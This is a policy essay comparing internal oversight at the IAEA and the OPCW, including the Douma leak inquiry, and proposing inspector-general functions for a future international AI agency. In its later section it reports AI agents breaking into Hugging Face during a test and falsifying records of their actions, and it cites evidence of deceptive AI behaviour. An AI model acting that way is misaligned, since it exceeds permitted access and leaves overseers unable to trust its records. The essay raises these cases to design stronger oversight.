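The IAEA's director general set up its Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) in 2001. It is separate from the UN office of the same name. Under the IAEA's *OIOS Charter* (2014), the director general approves the charter and the office's yearly work plan. The Board of Governors, the 35 member states that supervise the agency, is only informed of the charter. If someone compromises the office's independence, its director must tell the director general, who could be the person who compromised it.

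The IAEA's internal oversight office reports to the director general "to guarantee independence and objectivity", according to the agency's *Office of Internal Oversight Services*. This protects an auditor from the head of the department under review, but not from the director general. However, the office's director has "direct and unrestricted access" to the Board, as the IAEA (2023) told its members, and the Board receives a yearly report on the office's work.

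At the OPCW, member states have more control over the rules. The Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a seat, approved the OPCW's *Charter of the Office of Internal Oversight* (2018) and a revision a year later. But the office's yearly report goes through the director-general and the 41-member Executive Council, who can add comments, before it reaches the Conference.

India's national audit office is the IAEA's external auditor, and the OPCW's members elected it as theirs in 2021. Both agencies publish their accounts with the auditor's report. At the OPCW, a diplomat from one member state, who in March 2026 was Shiho Bamba of Japan, leads consultations on the internal and external auditors' reports (OPCW, 2026). An OPCW advisory body on finance also reads the internal auditors' yearly report, but its experts come from member states. The Joint Inspection Unit adds little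 oversight of either agency, because the OPCW does not take part in it and the IAEA's Board does not consider its reports.

The OPCW's oversight office is small. Its *Annual Report of the Office of Internal Oversight* (2020) lists eight posts for 2019, four of them clerical or technical, and spending of about €884,000. That was a little over 1% of the organization's budget. UN bodies spent an average of 0.25% on internal audit, but the OPCW's figure also covers evaluation and laboratory quality. The director's post was vacant for eight months, until 24 August.

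In 2016 the external auditor recommended that the office review its staffing, spend less time in working groups and keep more distance from management. The recommendation was still open at the end of 2019. In the same report, the director-general thanked the office's staff for their valuable advice as observers on various committees.

### How the agencies protect confidential information

The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets. Under its standard inspection agreement, a state can ask inspectors to read especially sensitive design documents on the state's own premises, so that no copy goes to the agency's headquarters in Vienna. An auditor in Vienna then cannot check the inspector's reading against the document. The agency may publish summary information about a country's nuclear material only if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree.

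The OPCW sorts confidential information into three levels, the highest of which is "Highly Protected". Staff sign secrecy agreements that still bind them after they leave. In April 2018 four Russian intelligence agents were caught trying to hack the organization's wifi from a car park next door, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026). Al-Bab is the website of Brian Whitaker, a British journalist and longstanding critic of people who deny chemical attacks in Syria.

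The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW enforces, requires the organization's director-general to investigate suspected breaches of confidentiality and to discipline staff who commit them. Under the treaty, the organization is not liable for its staff's breaches. A company whose trade secret leaks after an inspection therefore has to rely mostly on its government.

If a breach involves both a member state and the OPCW, the state can take the matter to the Commission for the Settlement of Disputes Related to Confidentiality, or Confidentiality Commission. States nominate its members, who come from different regions. Under a 1998 agreement, the Permanent Court of Arbitration, a separate body in The Hague, keeps the Commission's records and handles its paperwork, so the OPCW's own staff do not run a case in which the OPCW is a party. Melono (2024), in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth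 Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, described an exercise in which members would try to settle an invented dispute by conciliation and arbitration. There is no public record of a real dispute.

The Commission deals with complaints that secret information was disclosed. An inspector who thinks the OPCW has wrongly kept a finding secret cannot bring a case to it.

### What auditors can learn about inspections

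The OPCW's auditors work inside its inspectorate. In 2019 they examined how the unit that handles inspections of chemical weapons destruction created, stored and transferred confidential information. In a second audit, they tested who could access the computer network that holds such information. The two audits produced five of the office's ten critical recommendations that year.

The public report describes the year's travel audit in detail, including whether the OPCW should join airlines' corporate frequent-flyer programmes. For the two audits of confidential information, it gives little more than the number of recommendations. This is sensible because describing a weak control would help someone exploit it, but it leaves outsiders with the least information about the most important audits.

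The audits tested whether inspectors looked after their files. An inspector could store every document correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

The IAEA's charter gives its auditors direct access to all staff, records and premises, with no exception for inspection files. It also requires them to follow the agency's other rules, including those on confidentiality. If an inspector refused to show auditors a country's file, the director general would presumably decide whether they could see it.

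Laboratory work is easier to check, because someone can prepare a sample with known contents. The OPCW tests laboratories this way. In 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, was poisoned. Russia's foreign minister announced that a laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and suggested that it was the poison. The OPCW explained that it had put the BZ in a control sample to test the laboratory.

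The OPCW's oversight office also certifies the instruments that inspectors use to identify chemicals. The office audits the quality of its own certification work. That alone would be a weak check, but the Dutch accreditation council also assesses the work.

Auditors cannot confirm that an inspection found everything, because they have no list of what a government is hiding. The best tests of inspections have come from wars and changes of government. The IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s and reported no diversion of material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers uncovered a large secret weapons programme. The IAEA's Board responded in 1997 with a new type of agreement that gives inspectors more information and access.

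In a more recent example, Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons. Since that government fell in December 2024, the OPCW has learned of more than 100 others that may have been involved, according to Al-Bab. By spring 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 of them and thought Syria might have been required to declare at least four. The OPCW had never accepted Syria's declaration as complete, so it was not fully deceived, but it did not know how much was missing, and an audit of its procedures would probably not have revealed this.

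### The Douma leak

On 7 April 2018 an attack killed 43 people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. The United States, Britain and France blamed Assad's government and bombed Syrian targets a week later. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission, which could establish whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them. The mission's final report, in March 2019, found "reasonable grounds" to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used.

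In May 2019 a website run by academics who dispute Syrian chemical attacks published a leaked engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. Henderson thought that two gas cylinders found at the scene had more likely been placed there by hand than dropped from the air, which would suggest that rebels had staged the attack. The final report had not mentioned his assessment.

The director-general, Fernando Arias, opened an investigation in July and put his deputy, Odette Melono, in charge. According to *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General at the Briefing* (Melono, 2020), two outside investigators assisted her. They interviewed 29 people and examined emails and a USB drive. The OPCW published its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* on 6 February 2020. The report called the two suspects Inspectors A and B. They were Henderson and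 Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had written most of the mission's first draft report.

The investigators found that Henderson had ignored an instruction not to contact outsiders about the cylinders and had recruited university professors to help him. The USB drive he gave them contained Highly Protected material, though he had said everything on it was public. He had also shown his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. The investigators also found that Whelan had discussed secret details with OPCW staff after leaving in August 2018. They called the breaches deliberate and serious.

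The investigators did not establish who had given the assessment to the website. According to their report, neither Henderson nor Whelan cooperated. Henderson refused to say with whom he had shared the document, and Whelan would review the draft report only on conditions that the OPCW rejected.

### The inspectors' complaint and the OPCW's reply

Whelan's main objection concerns a June 2018 meeting with German military toxicologists. Maté (2026), in *‘Highly Protected’*, reports that the toxicologists thought the victims' sudden collapse and heavy foaming at the mouth did not fit chlorine poisoning. Maté writes for The Grayzone, an American outlet that has long disputed the Douma findings. The final report mentioned neither the meeting nor the toxicologists' opinion.

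Whelan wrote to Arias about this in March and April 2019 (Whelan, 2026). He says Arias's reply in June ignored his concerns and reminded him of his secrecy agreement. He also quotes an internal email in which Arias's chief of cabinet passed on an instruction "to not engage with this person". The OPCW later submitted that email in his legal case.

Arias told member states in 2020 that the two men were not whistleblowers but people "who could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". According to the OPCW's report, Henderson was not a member of the mission and had not seen its witness interviews, its laboratory results or the work of three outside experts on the cylinders. The mission did most of its analysis in its last seven months, and Whelan had left before the final six. He had also agreed in writing to the shorter interim report that the OPCW released in mid-2018.

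This is a strong reply to Henderson, because the mission replaced an assessment based on partial evidence with work by specialists who had more of it. It is a weaker reply to Whelan on the toxicologists. He had been at the meeting, and later evidence might explain why the mission rejected their opinion, but not why the report left it out. The OPCW acknowledged in its legal papers that the toxicology information "was not included in the Final Report", which Maté presents as an admission of a cover-up. The acknowledgement confirms the omission, but not the motive or that the toxicologists were right.

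Other evidence supports the finding that there was a chemical attack. In 2023 a separate OPCW team, assigned to identify attackers, concluded after nearly two years that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. Its toxicologist thought the symptoms were broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. Maté objects that this expert relied on selected witness accounts and did not address the foaming visible in videos. In 2018 *The New York Times* and the research group Forensic Architecture had also concluded, from photographs and video, that one of the cylinders fell from the air. One can accept all this and still think the mission should have reported the German opinion and explained why it disagreed.

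Whelan challenged his punishment, which included a lifetime ban on working for the OPCW, at the International Labour Organization's tribunal. In late 2025 the tribunal ruled that the OPCW had not followed due process and awarded him €20,000, according to Al-Bab. He had asked for €350,000. The case was about how the OPCW had disciplined him, although some of his supporters said the ruling had vindicated his account of Douma.

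### Who leaked, and whether the work was sound

The OPCW's confidentiality rules prepared it well for the first of these questions. The treaty required the director-general to investigate, the rules set out a procedure, and outside investigators reported within about seven months. But they did not find out who leaked the document, and a tribunal later faulted the treatment of one of the accused.

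No procedure existed for deciding whether the mission had dealt properly with its own dissenters.

| Body | What it can examine | What it did about Douma |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality inquiry | Whether staff broke secrecy rules | Found that Henderson and Whelan had |
| Office of Internal Oversight | Management, spending and controls | None of its six audits and evaluations in 2019 covered the mission |
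| Confidentiality Commission | Breaches that involve a member state and the OPCW | The two inspectors could not bring a case |
| International Labour Organization's tribunal | Whether the OPCW treated its staff lawfully | Ruled on Whelan's punishment |
| 2023 identification team | Who carried out the attack | Blamed the Syrian air force |

The 2023 team came closest, because it re-examined the physical evidence with new experts. But it worked for the same organization, and its job was to identify the attacker, not to judge how colleagues had written an earlier report. The oversight office would have been poorly suited to the task, because it had no director when the document leaked and its auditors specialized in management and controls.

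Member states could ask questions, as the Syrian Mission to the OPCW did in its *Note Verbal* (2020), which listed questions about the leak inquiry and asked the organization to publish the answers. But Syria's government was the suspect, and its ally Russia had spread false claims about earlier attacks. Their stake in the case made it easy for other governments to dismiss the inspectors' complaint and awkward for a neutral government to take it up.

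After the inquiry, the OPCW promised more confidentiality training, yearly declarations by staff that they understood the rules, and a review of its code of conduct. None of these measures gave inspectors a way to record a scientific disagreement or have someone outside the team consider it.

Secrecy was not a good reason to avoid such a review. The OPCW had already trusted outside engineers with evidence about the cylinders and outside investigators with the leak inquiry. The Executive Council could have appointed a few scientists on the same terms to read the whole file, including the German opinion, and publish their conclusions without naming witnesses or experts. Governments might then demand a review of every report whose findings they disliked. The Council could limit this by accepting only objections that a member of the inspection team had put in writing before the report came out.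 Whelan might have qualified, since Maté says Whelan protested by email about a draft of the interim report. Henderson would not have qualified because he was not on the team.

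## What inspector-general functions would an international AI agency need?

An international agency that inspected AI developers would, like the IAEA and the OPCW, have to protect other people's secrets while still letting someone check its work. Governments have not created such an agency, but researchers have published detailed plans for one. These plans are far more specific about what the agency should inspect than about who should oversee it.

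### Which international AI bodies exist

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses research and does not inspect companies. Its 40 members began a three-year term on 12 February 2026 (Mills, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, 2026). Their preliminary report came out on 1 July (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026), days before governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate", but McNeil, who quotes the phrase in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (2026), thinks its claim to independence still needs evidence.

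China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026, with 29 signatory countries by Mills's count. A month earlier, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, had scored 15 AI bodies and agreements out of five, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO got one point. Its main stated purpose is to widen access to AI in countries that lack it, which does not require inspectors.

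National bodies do most official testing of advanced AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test them under voluntary agreements with the companies, according to Accascina's *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (2026). Accascina found no multilateral body with technical staff able to examine a laboratory's work. The nearest exception is a regional body, the European Commission, which has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models under EU law since August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

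Twenty-two political leaders asked UN members on 21 September 2026 to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain thresholds (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They wanted independent evaluators to examine AI companies but did not say who would examine the new institution.

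Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched the call with Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wants to keep other forms open so that nobody rejects it just for being part of the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. The choice would affect oversight, because an agency under the Secretary-General would come under OIOS and the Board of Auditors, while a separate organization would have only the oversight that its founders wrote into its statute.

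### What the proposals provide for

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes an International AI Agency with three tasks borrowed from the IAEA: setting standards for the most advanced models, monitoring whether states and companies follow them, and helping other countries share the benefits. Monitoring would start with comparing companies' published policies with what they actually do. Remote checks on chips would follow, and eventually auditors would visit data centres. Belfield recognizes that inspections could reveal secrets and wants pilot projects to find methods that avoid this. But Belfield names no auditor or investigator for the agency itself when describing its tasks and founding steps. If its founders copied the IAEA completely, the agency would have an oversight office whose charter and work plan the director general approves.

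The most detailed legal text is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers AI much smarter than humans an extinction risk. Their draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, about a quarter of what they estimate the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The treaty's technical body could examine all the training code and data and ask for copies of the model.

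Under this draft, an executive council, at first only the United States and China, would appoint the technical body's director-general for four years, renewable once. The council would also adopt the budget, oversee the technical body, and have the power to recall the director-general. The draft requires logs of who looks at developers' data and forbids inspectors to take storage devices away. It also gives whistleblowers strong protection, including asylum. But this protection covers people who report breaches of the treaty or risks of human extinction, so it would probably not help an accountant who reported embezzlement by the director-general.

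The article that sets up the treaty's organs does not provide for an inspector general or an external auditor. It lets the director-general create and disband technical divisions, so a director-general under audit could disband the audit unit if it were set up as one of those divisions.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work in progress from the research organization Forethought, describes a joint laboratory rather than an inspectorate. A group of mostly rich democracies would hire companies to build AI that could do essentially all economically useful work. The project would be modeled on Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide ordinary matters alone, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds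 of the founding members.

The main safeguards in Forethought's plan are technical and are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project. The project would encrypt its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and split them among the founding members, two-thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock them. Leaders of every founding country could also shut down the project's data centres.

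An international AI agency would need a way to deal with contractors who overcharge. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue. An external auditor who set materiality at 1% of that sum would look for errors above $10 billion. Forethought's plan names no auditor or investigator and does not list choosing one as a major decision, so the United States could presumably hire or dismiss an inspector general by itself.

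*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that other researchers have looked to the civil aviation agency, the UN's climate panel and the physics laboratory CERN as models. Robert Trager (2026), who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sees little hope of a binding treaty between the United States and China for now. Trager's *Foreign Affairs* essay of 3 December instead proposes a standard-setting body modelled on the boards that govern global finance. This body would hold fewer secrets and need less oversight than an inspectorate.

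The proposals understandably leave this out, since their main purpose is to show that states could verify an agreement at all. Scher and colleagues say a real treaty would need many details that they leave to annexes. But rules on appointment and dismissal are hard to settle in an annex, because they limit the powers that the main text gives the council and the director-general.

### What would be new to audit

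An AI agency would buy furniture and pay salaries like any other organization, and ordinary auditors could check this spending. Other parts of its work have no close equivalent at the UN.

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and notice that some is missing. If an employee at an international AI agency copies a model's weights, the original stays where it was, and the only trace may be a log entry showing who opened the file. The agency's security would therefore depend on that log and on someone reading it.

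The agency would need expensive chips to test models. An employee could use them for a private project, and the accounts would still correctly show that the agency had bought chips and paid for electricity. To find the misuse, an auditor would have to compare the jobs that ran on the chips with the tests that managers had approved.

An inspector general would need to check whether the agency's tests work. An evaluator who follows every step may still miss a dangerous ability, just as the IAEA's regular inspections missed Iraq's secret programme in the 1980s. AI models, unlike uranium, may also deceive the people testing them. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's AI panel, cited "growing evidence of deceptive AI behavior" when the panel released its preliminary report. The agency's tools may be weak as well. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the international proposals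 depend on tools that do not yet exist at the necessary standard, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model.

An understaffed agency would be tempted to let AI agents read code and run tests. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026) reported that the UN panel examined the case in its first thematic brief. Bengio said that a real system had combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Trager adds that the agents found a way to falsify the records of what they had done. If the agency's own agents could reach its access logs, nobody could rely on the logs.

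**Power over who may build what.** Scher and colleagues would let the director-general change the limits on training for 30 days without the council's prior approval if waiting would pose a security risk. A director could misuse that power to delay a rival of a company from their own country. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, and the company disabled both for everyone for 18 days because it could not check users' nationality. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence for the order and how anyone could review it. An international agency would face the same questions from many governments at once.

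A powerful state might also protect itself or an ally. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that in the nuclear regime, states with nuclear weapons or a Security Council veto can shield themselves and their allies from referral and sanctions. Scher and colleagues' draft has the same weakness, since a surprise inspection would need the consent of both the United States and China.

### Six functions

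The list below is inferred from the failures and successes of existing organizations. None of the proposals contains the whole list, but the last column shows which parts they already cover.

| Function | Reason in the record | What the proposals already contain |
|---|---|---|
| Financial audit | UNOPS received a clean opinion for the year its investment scheme fell apart | A council adopts the budget (Scher and colleagues) |
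| Investigation of staff and of the head | The ICC had to improvise an inquiry into its prosecutor | The council can recall the director-general, but nobody investigates (Scher and colleagues) |
| Technical review of tests and inspections | The OPCW had no procedure for judging its inspectors' dissent over Douma | Tests of AI models, but no review of the agency's own tests (Scher and colleagues) |
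| Audit of access logs and computing use | Two audits of confidential files and networks produced half of the OPCW oversight office's critical recommendations in 2019 | Access logs (Scher and colleagues); split, encrypted weights (Forethought) |
| Protected reporting | OIOS investigated Anders Kompass after he passed on reports of child abuse | Protection for people who report breaches of the treaty (Scher and colleagues) |
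| Reports to states, with a secret annex | The Security Council never received the Oil-for-Food audits | Unfiltered information for the United States and China only (Scher and colleagues) |

The financial audit should stay with external auditors, as it does across the UN system. Two national audit offices from different regions would be better than one, because each could challenge the other. The inspector general would look for frauds too small to meet the external auditors' threshold.

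The inspector general could investigate ordinary staff, but should pass any complaint about the head of the agency to outside investigators the governing body has already chosen. Complaints about the inspector general or a deputy should also go to these investigators. People other than the investigators would then judge the findings and decide the penalty. The ICC and WIPO did not clearly arrange this separation.

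Technical reviewers could repeat a random sample of the agency's tests. They could also test the evaluators, much as the OPCW tests laboratories by sending them samples whose contents it already knows. Reviewers would prepare a model with a hidden dangerous ability, mix it in with the evaluators' ordinary work and see whether they found it. This would measure how often the tests miss something, a figure that auditors of nuclear inspections have never had. The evaluators might miss different things in real models, so a good score would not prove much about the hardest cases.

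Evaluators who disagreed with a report would record their objections before it was published, and outside scientists would then read the whole file. Choosing those scientists would be difficult because governments usually want geographical balance but also need people whose judgment other experts respect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) describes the same tension at the UN's panel and warns that such institutions wither when they lose the balance between the two.

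The agency should copy every access log, as it is written, to storage that only the inspector general controls, so that neither the agency's head, its computer staff, nor an AI agent could alter both copies. Reviewers would look for people who opened files unrelated to their work and for computing jobs that no manager had approved. They could do most of this without reading any developer's secrets, because a log shows which file someone opened but not its contents.

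The agency could adopt the whistleblower protection in Scher and colleagues' draft almost unchanged, if it also covered reports of misconduct within the agency. Someone the agency's head does not control would have to decide who received protection. At the UN, the heads of both offices that handle requests for protection were drawn into the Kompass case.

The inspector general would send every report to all members of the governing body at the same time and publish a version without the sensitive details, which governments could read in an annex at the agency. The annex should describe which safeguard failed and how, but never reproduce a developer's test results, or the oversight reports would become a good way to obtain them. The inspector general would decide what went into the annex after hearing from the agency's head and the developer.

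Some of the secrecy could also be temporary. In October 2026, about 400 scientists called for an international registry of serious AI security incidents that would eventually become public, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A similar rule could make most annexes public after a few years, once the developer had fixed the weakness.

### Appointment, removal, budget and access

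The following rules are also inferences, and several combine protections that existing organizations use separately.

A panel of auditors-general would publish a shortlist of candidates, and the governing body would choose one. In Forethought's project, the choice should count as a major decision, so that the United States could not make it alone. In Scher and colleagues' treaty, the United States and China would have to agree on a candidate, and they might agree only on someone harmless or leave the post empty. The treaty could therefore set a deadline, after which the panel would appoint its first choice.

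The inspector general would serve one term of about seven years and could not take another job at the agency. The agency could also adopt the Joint Inspection Unit's three-year ban on inspectors working for organizations they have inspected, and extend it to AI developers, which pay far more than international organizations do.

Only the governing body could remove the inspector general, and only after outside judges had confirmed that a reason listed in the treaty applied. At the Global Fund, judges ruled on the inspector general's dismissal years after it happened. During the hearing, the inspector general would stay on full pay and a deputy from another country would run open investigations.

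The treaty should set the budget of the inspector general's office by formula, as the Oil-for-Food inquiry recommended for OIOS. A share of the agency's staff costs would work better than a share of its total spending, which would jump every time the agency bought chips. Nothing in the record shows what the share should be. The office should be exempt from hiring freezes like the one that held back OIOS.

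The inspector general would have a right to every record without having to ask the agency's lawyers first, unlike the Global Fund's investigators, who must ask lawyers for access to staff emails. If anyone refused the inspector general a record, every member of the governing body would hear about it within a few days.

Intelligence from governments is the hardest case. Scher and colleagues note that under the usual intelligence-sharing rules, the recipient needs the provider's permission to pass material on, potentially even to oversight bodies. If the agency adopted that rule without exceptions, a government could hide its dealings with the director by marking them as intelligence. Even if the contents stay closed, the inspector general should be able to see that the material exists, who received it and when.

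### Evaluators inside AI companies

Giving outsiders this much access has some precedent, since AI companies began to do something similar in the autumn of 2026. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access like that of its own employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

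In mid-November OpenAI described agreements with four groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Governments have older versions of this arrangement. For example, Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

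These agreements are good evidence that outsiders can work close to a developer's secrets, since two competing companies accepted the risk and one nonprofit now works inside both. They are weaker evidence that those outsiders can be independent, because the companies chose their evaluators, set the terms and could presumably end the arrangements. It is also too early to know whether the companies will redact only real secrets.

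An inspector general would need firmer terms, starting with a right of access in the treaty. The head of the agency could ask to redact or delay a report but would not decide the request, and any delay would have a fixed limit. Otherwise the head could hold a report back until after a difficult meeting.

### An accusation against the director

Suppose the agency tests a new model from a company in Country B and finds a way around its safeguards. The director-general comes from Country A. An analyst notices that the director-general's account opened the full results late at night and exported a copy, although directors-general normally read only a summary. Two weeks later, officials from Country A ask the company surprisingly precise questions about the weakness. The analyst suspects the director-general passed on the results.

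The table compares what would happen under rules like those of OIOS with what would happen under the design above.

| Stage | Rules like those of OIOS | The stronger design |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst reports it | To the internal oversight office | To the inspector general, who passes it to the outside investigators |
| Evidence | Logs from computer staff who work for the director | The inspector general's own copy of the logs |
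| The director during the inquiry | Stays in charge unless member states improvise | Loses access to test results at once, on full pay |
| Judgment | No clear rule | A standing panel of judges applies a published standard |
| Penalty | The director's own managers, or member states without a procedure | The governing body, with Country A abstaining |
| Who sees the findings | Any member state that asks for the report | Every member of the governing body, without the analyst's name |

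Under the first set of rules, the oversight office could open the case without anyone's permission, and its head might be brave enough to do so. But the inquiry could take most of a year, as OIOS's investigations usually do. Country A, like any other member, could ask for the report and might work out who had complained. For protection, the analyst would have to go to an ethics office that worked for the director. The most likely result is a confidential report that member states argue over and then drop, as they did at WIPO.

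An investigation would be faster under the stronger design, mainly because the investigators could check the logs on the first day. They should also warn the company within a few days, so that it could fix the weakness even if nobody proved who had revealed it.

The investigators could prove that the director's account made a copy, but they could not search a ministry in Country A to find out where the copy went. If the agency's rules only forbade giving secrets to a government, the case might collapse for lack of evidence, as some of the cases against UNRWA staff did. The rules should require anyone who exports test results to record a reason first. Failing to do so would then be misconduct in itself, though a lesser offence than espionage.

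This rule would also protect an innocent director. If the record showed that the director had exported the file for a meeting with the evaluators, the investigators could close the case in a few days. Someone else might have used the director's account, so the investigators would also compare the log with door records and ask where the director was that night.

Whether the director did anything wrong depends on the treaty. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body must give all its information to the United States and China. If Country A were one of them, the director would have given it information it was entitled to receive. If Country A were any other member, the director could cite a clause allowing disclosure when the director-general thinks it may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. An inspector general could not easily prove this belief was insincere, but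 could check whether the director had written it down at the time.

In Forethought's project, Country A might be the United States, with 52% of the votes. It would be unlikely to accept a rule that made it abstain. The other members could instead settle for publishing the judges' findings, whatever penalty followed. The United States could then keep its director, but everyone would know why the other members objected.

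### Would it work?

States may refuse all of this. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the September call, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). But this is mainly an objection to the agency, since a government that rejects the agency will never need to discuss its inspector general. If Washington and Beijing did agree to create one, each would worry that the other had recruited the agency's director. An inspector general whom both had approved would be an inexpensive way to reduce that worry.

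The two powers might instead rely on their own intelligence services, as Scher and colleagues' draft would allow. Other countries would benefit more from an inspector general but have less power to demand one. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea do have leverage, because they are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Forethought suggests that such countries could use this leverage to bargain for a place in a joint project, and they could also use it to bargain for oversight of the project.

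The oversight clauses for an international AI agency would need to be drafted in advance. Governments set up the International Energy Agency soon after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* presents it as an example of how quickly they can act in a crisis. They might create an AI agency the same way after a serious accident, and its drafters would probably use whatever clauses they already had. If they left oversight for later, it could take a long time to establish. The UN created OIOS 49 years after its own founding, and the IAEA set up its internal oversight office after 44 years.

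A shortage of experts is a more practical problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and that probably only a few hundred of them are critical to the most advanced work. The agency would struggle to hire such people on the salaries that international organizations pay. An inspector general who repeated one test in twenty would need only a handful, and could borrow some from national institutes or from the groups already working inside AI companies. Nobody should review tests of a model they helped build or had already evaluated. Reading access logs requires computer-security specialists, who are easier to find.

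The office would also attract spies, because its staff could see which secrets the agency held and who had handled them. It could limit the damage by letting staff read sensitive files only in secure rooms, keeping no copies, and requiring two people to open the most important files. Most of its work would use logs, so it would rarely need to open model weights. The external auditors should keep and check the records of the inspector general's access, since otherwise the office would be the only part of the agency that nobody monitored.

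Capture by industry could happen more slowly and without any crime. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which discusses a 2025 proposal for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency by 2028, counts capture among the risks for any such institution. AI research is a small field, so reviewers drawn from it will know the people whose models the agency tests and may come to share their view of which risks are serious. A ban on later industry jobs would reduce the financial incentive but not the influence of friendships or shared opinions. Published scores from the planted models would be harder to explain away, because they would show how many hidden dangers the agency's evaluators had missed.
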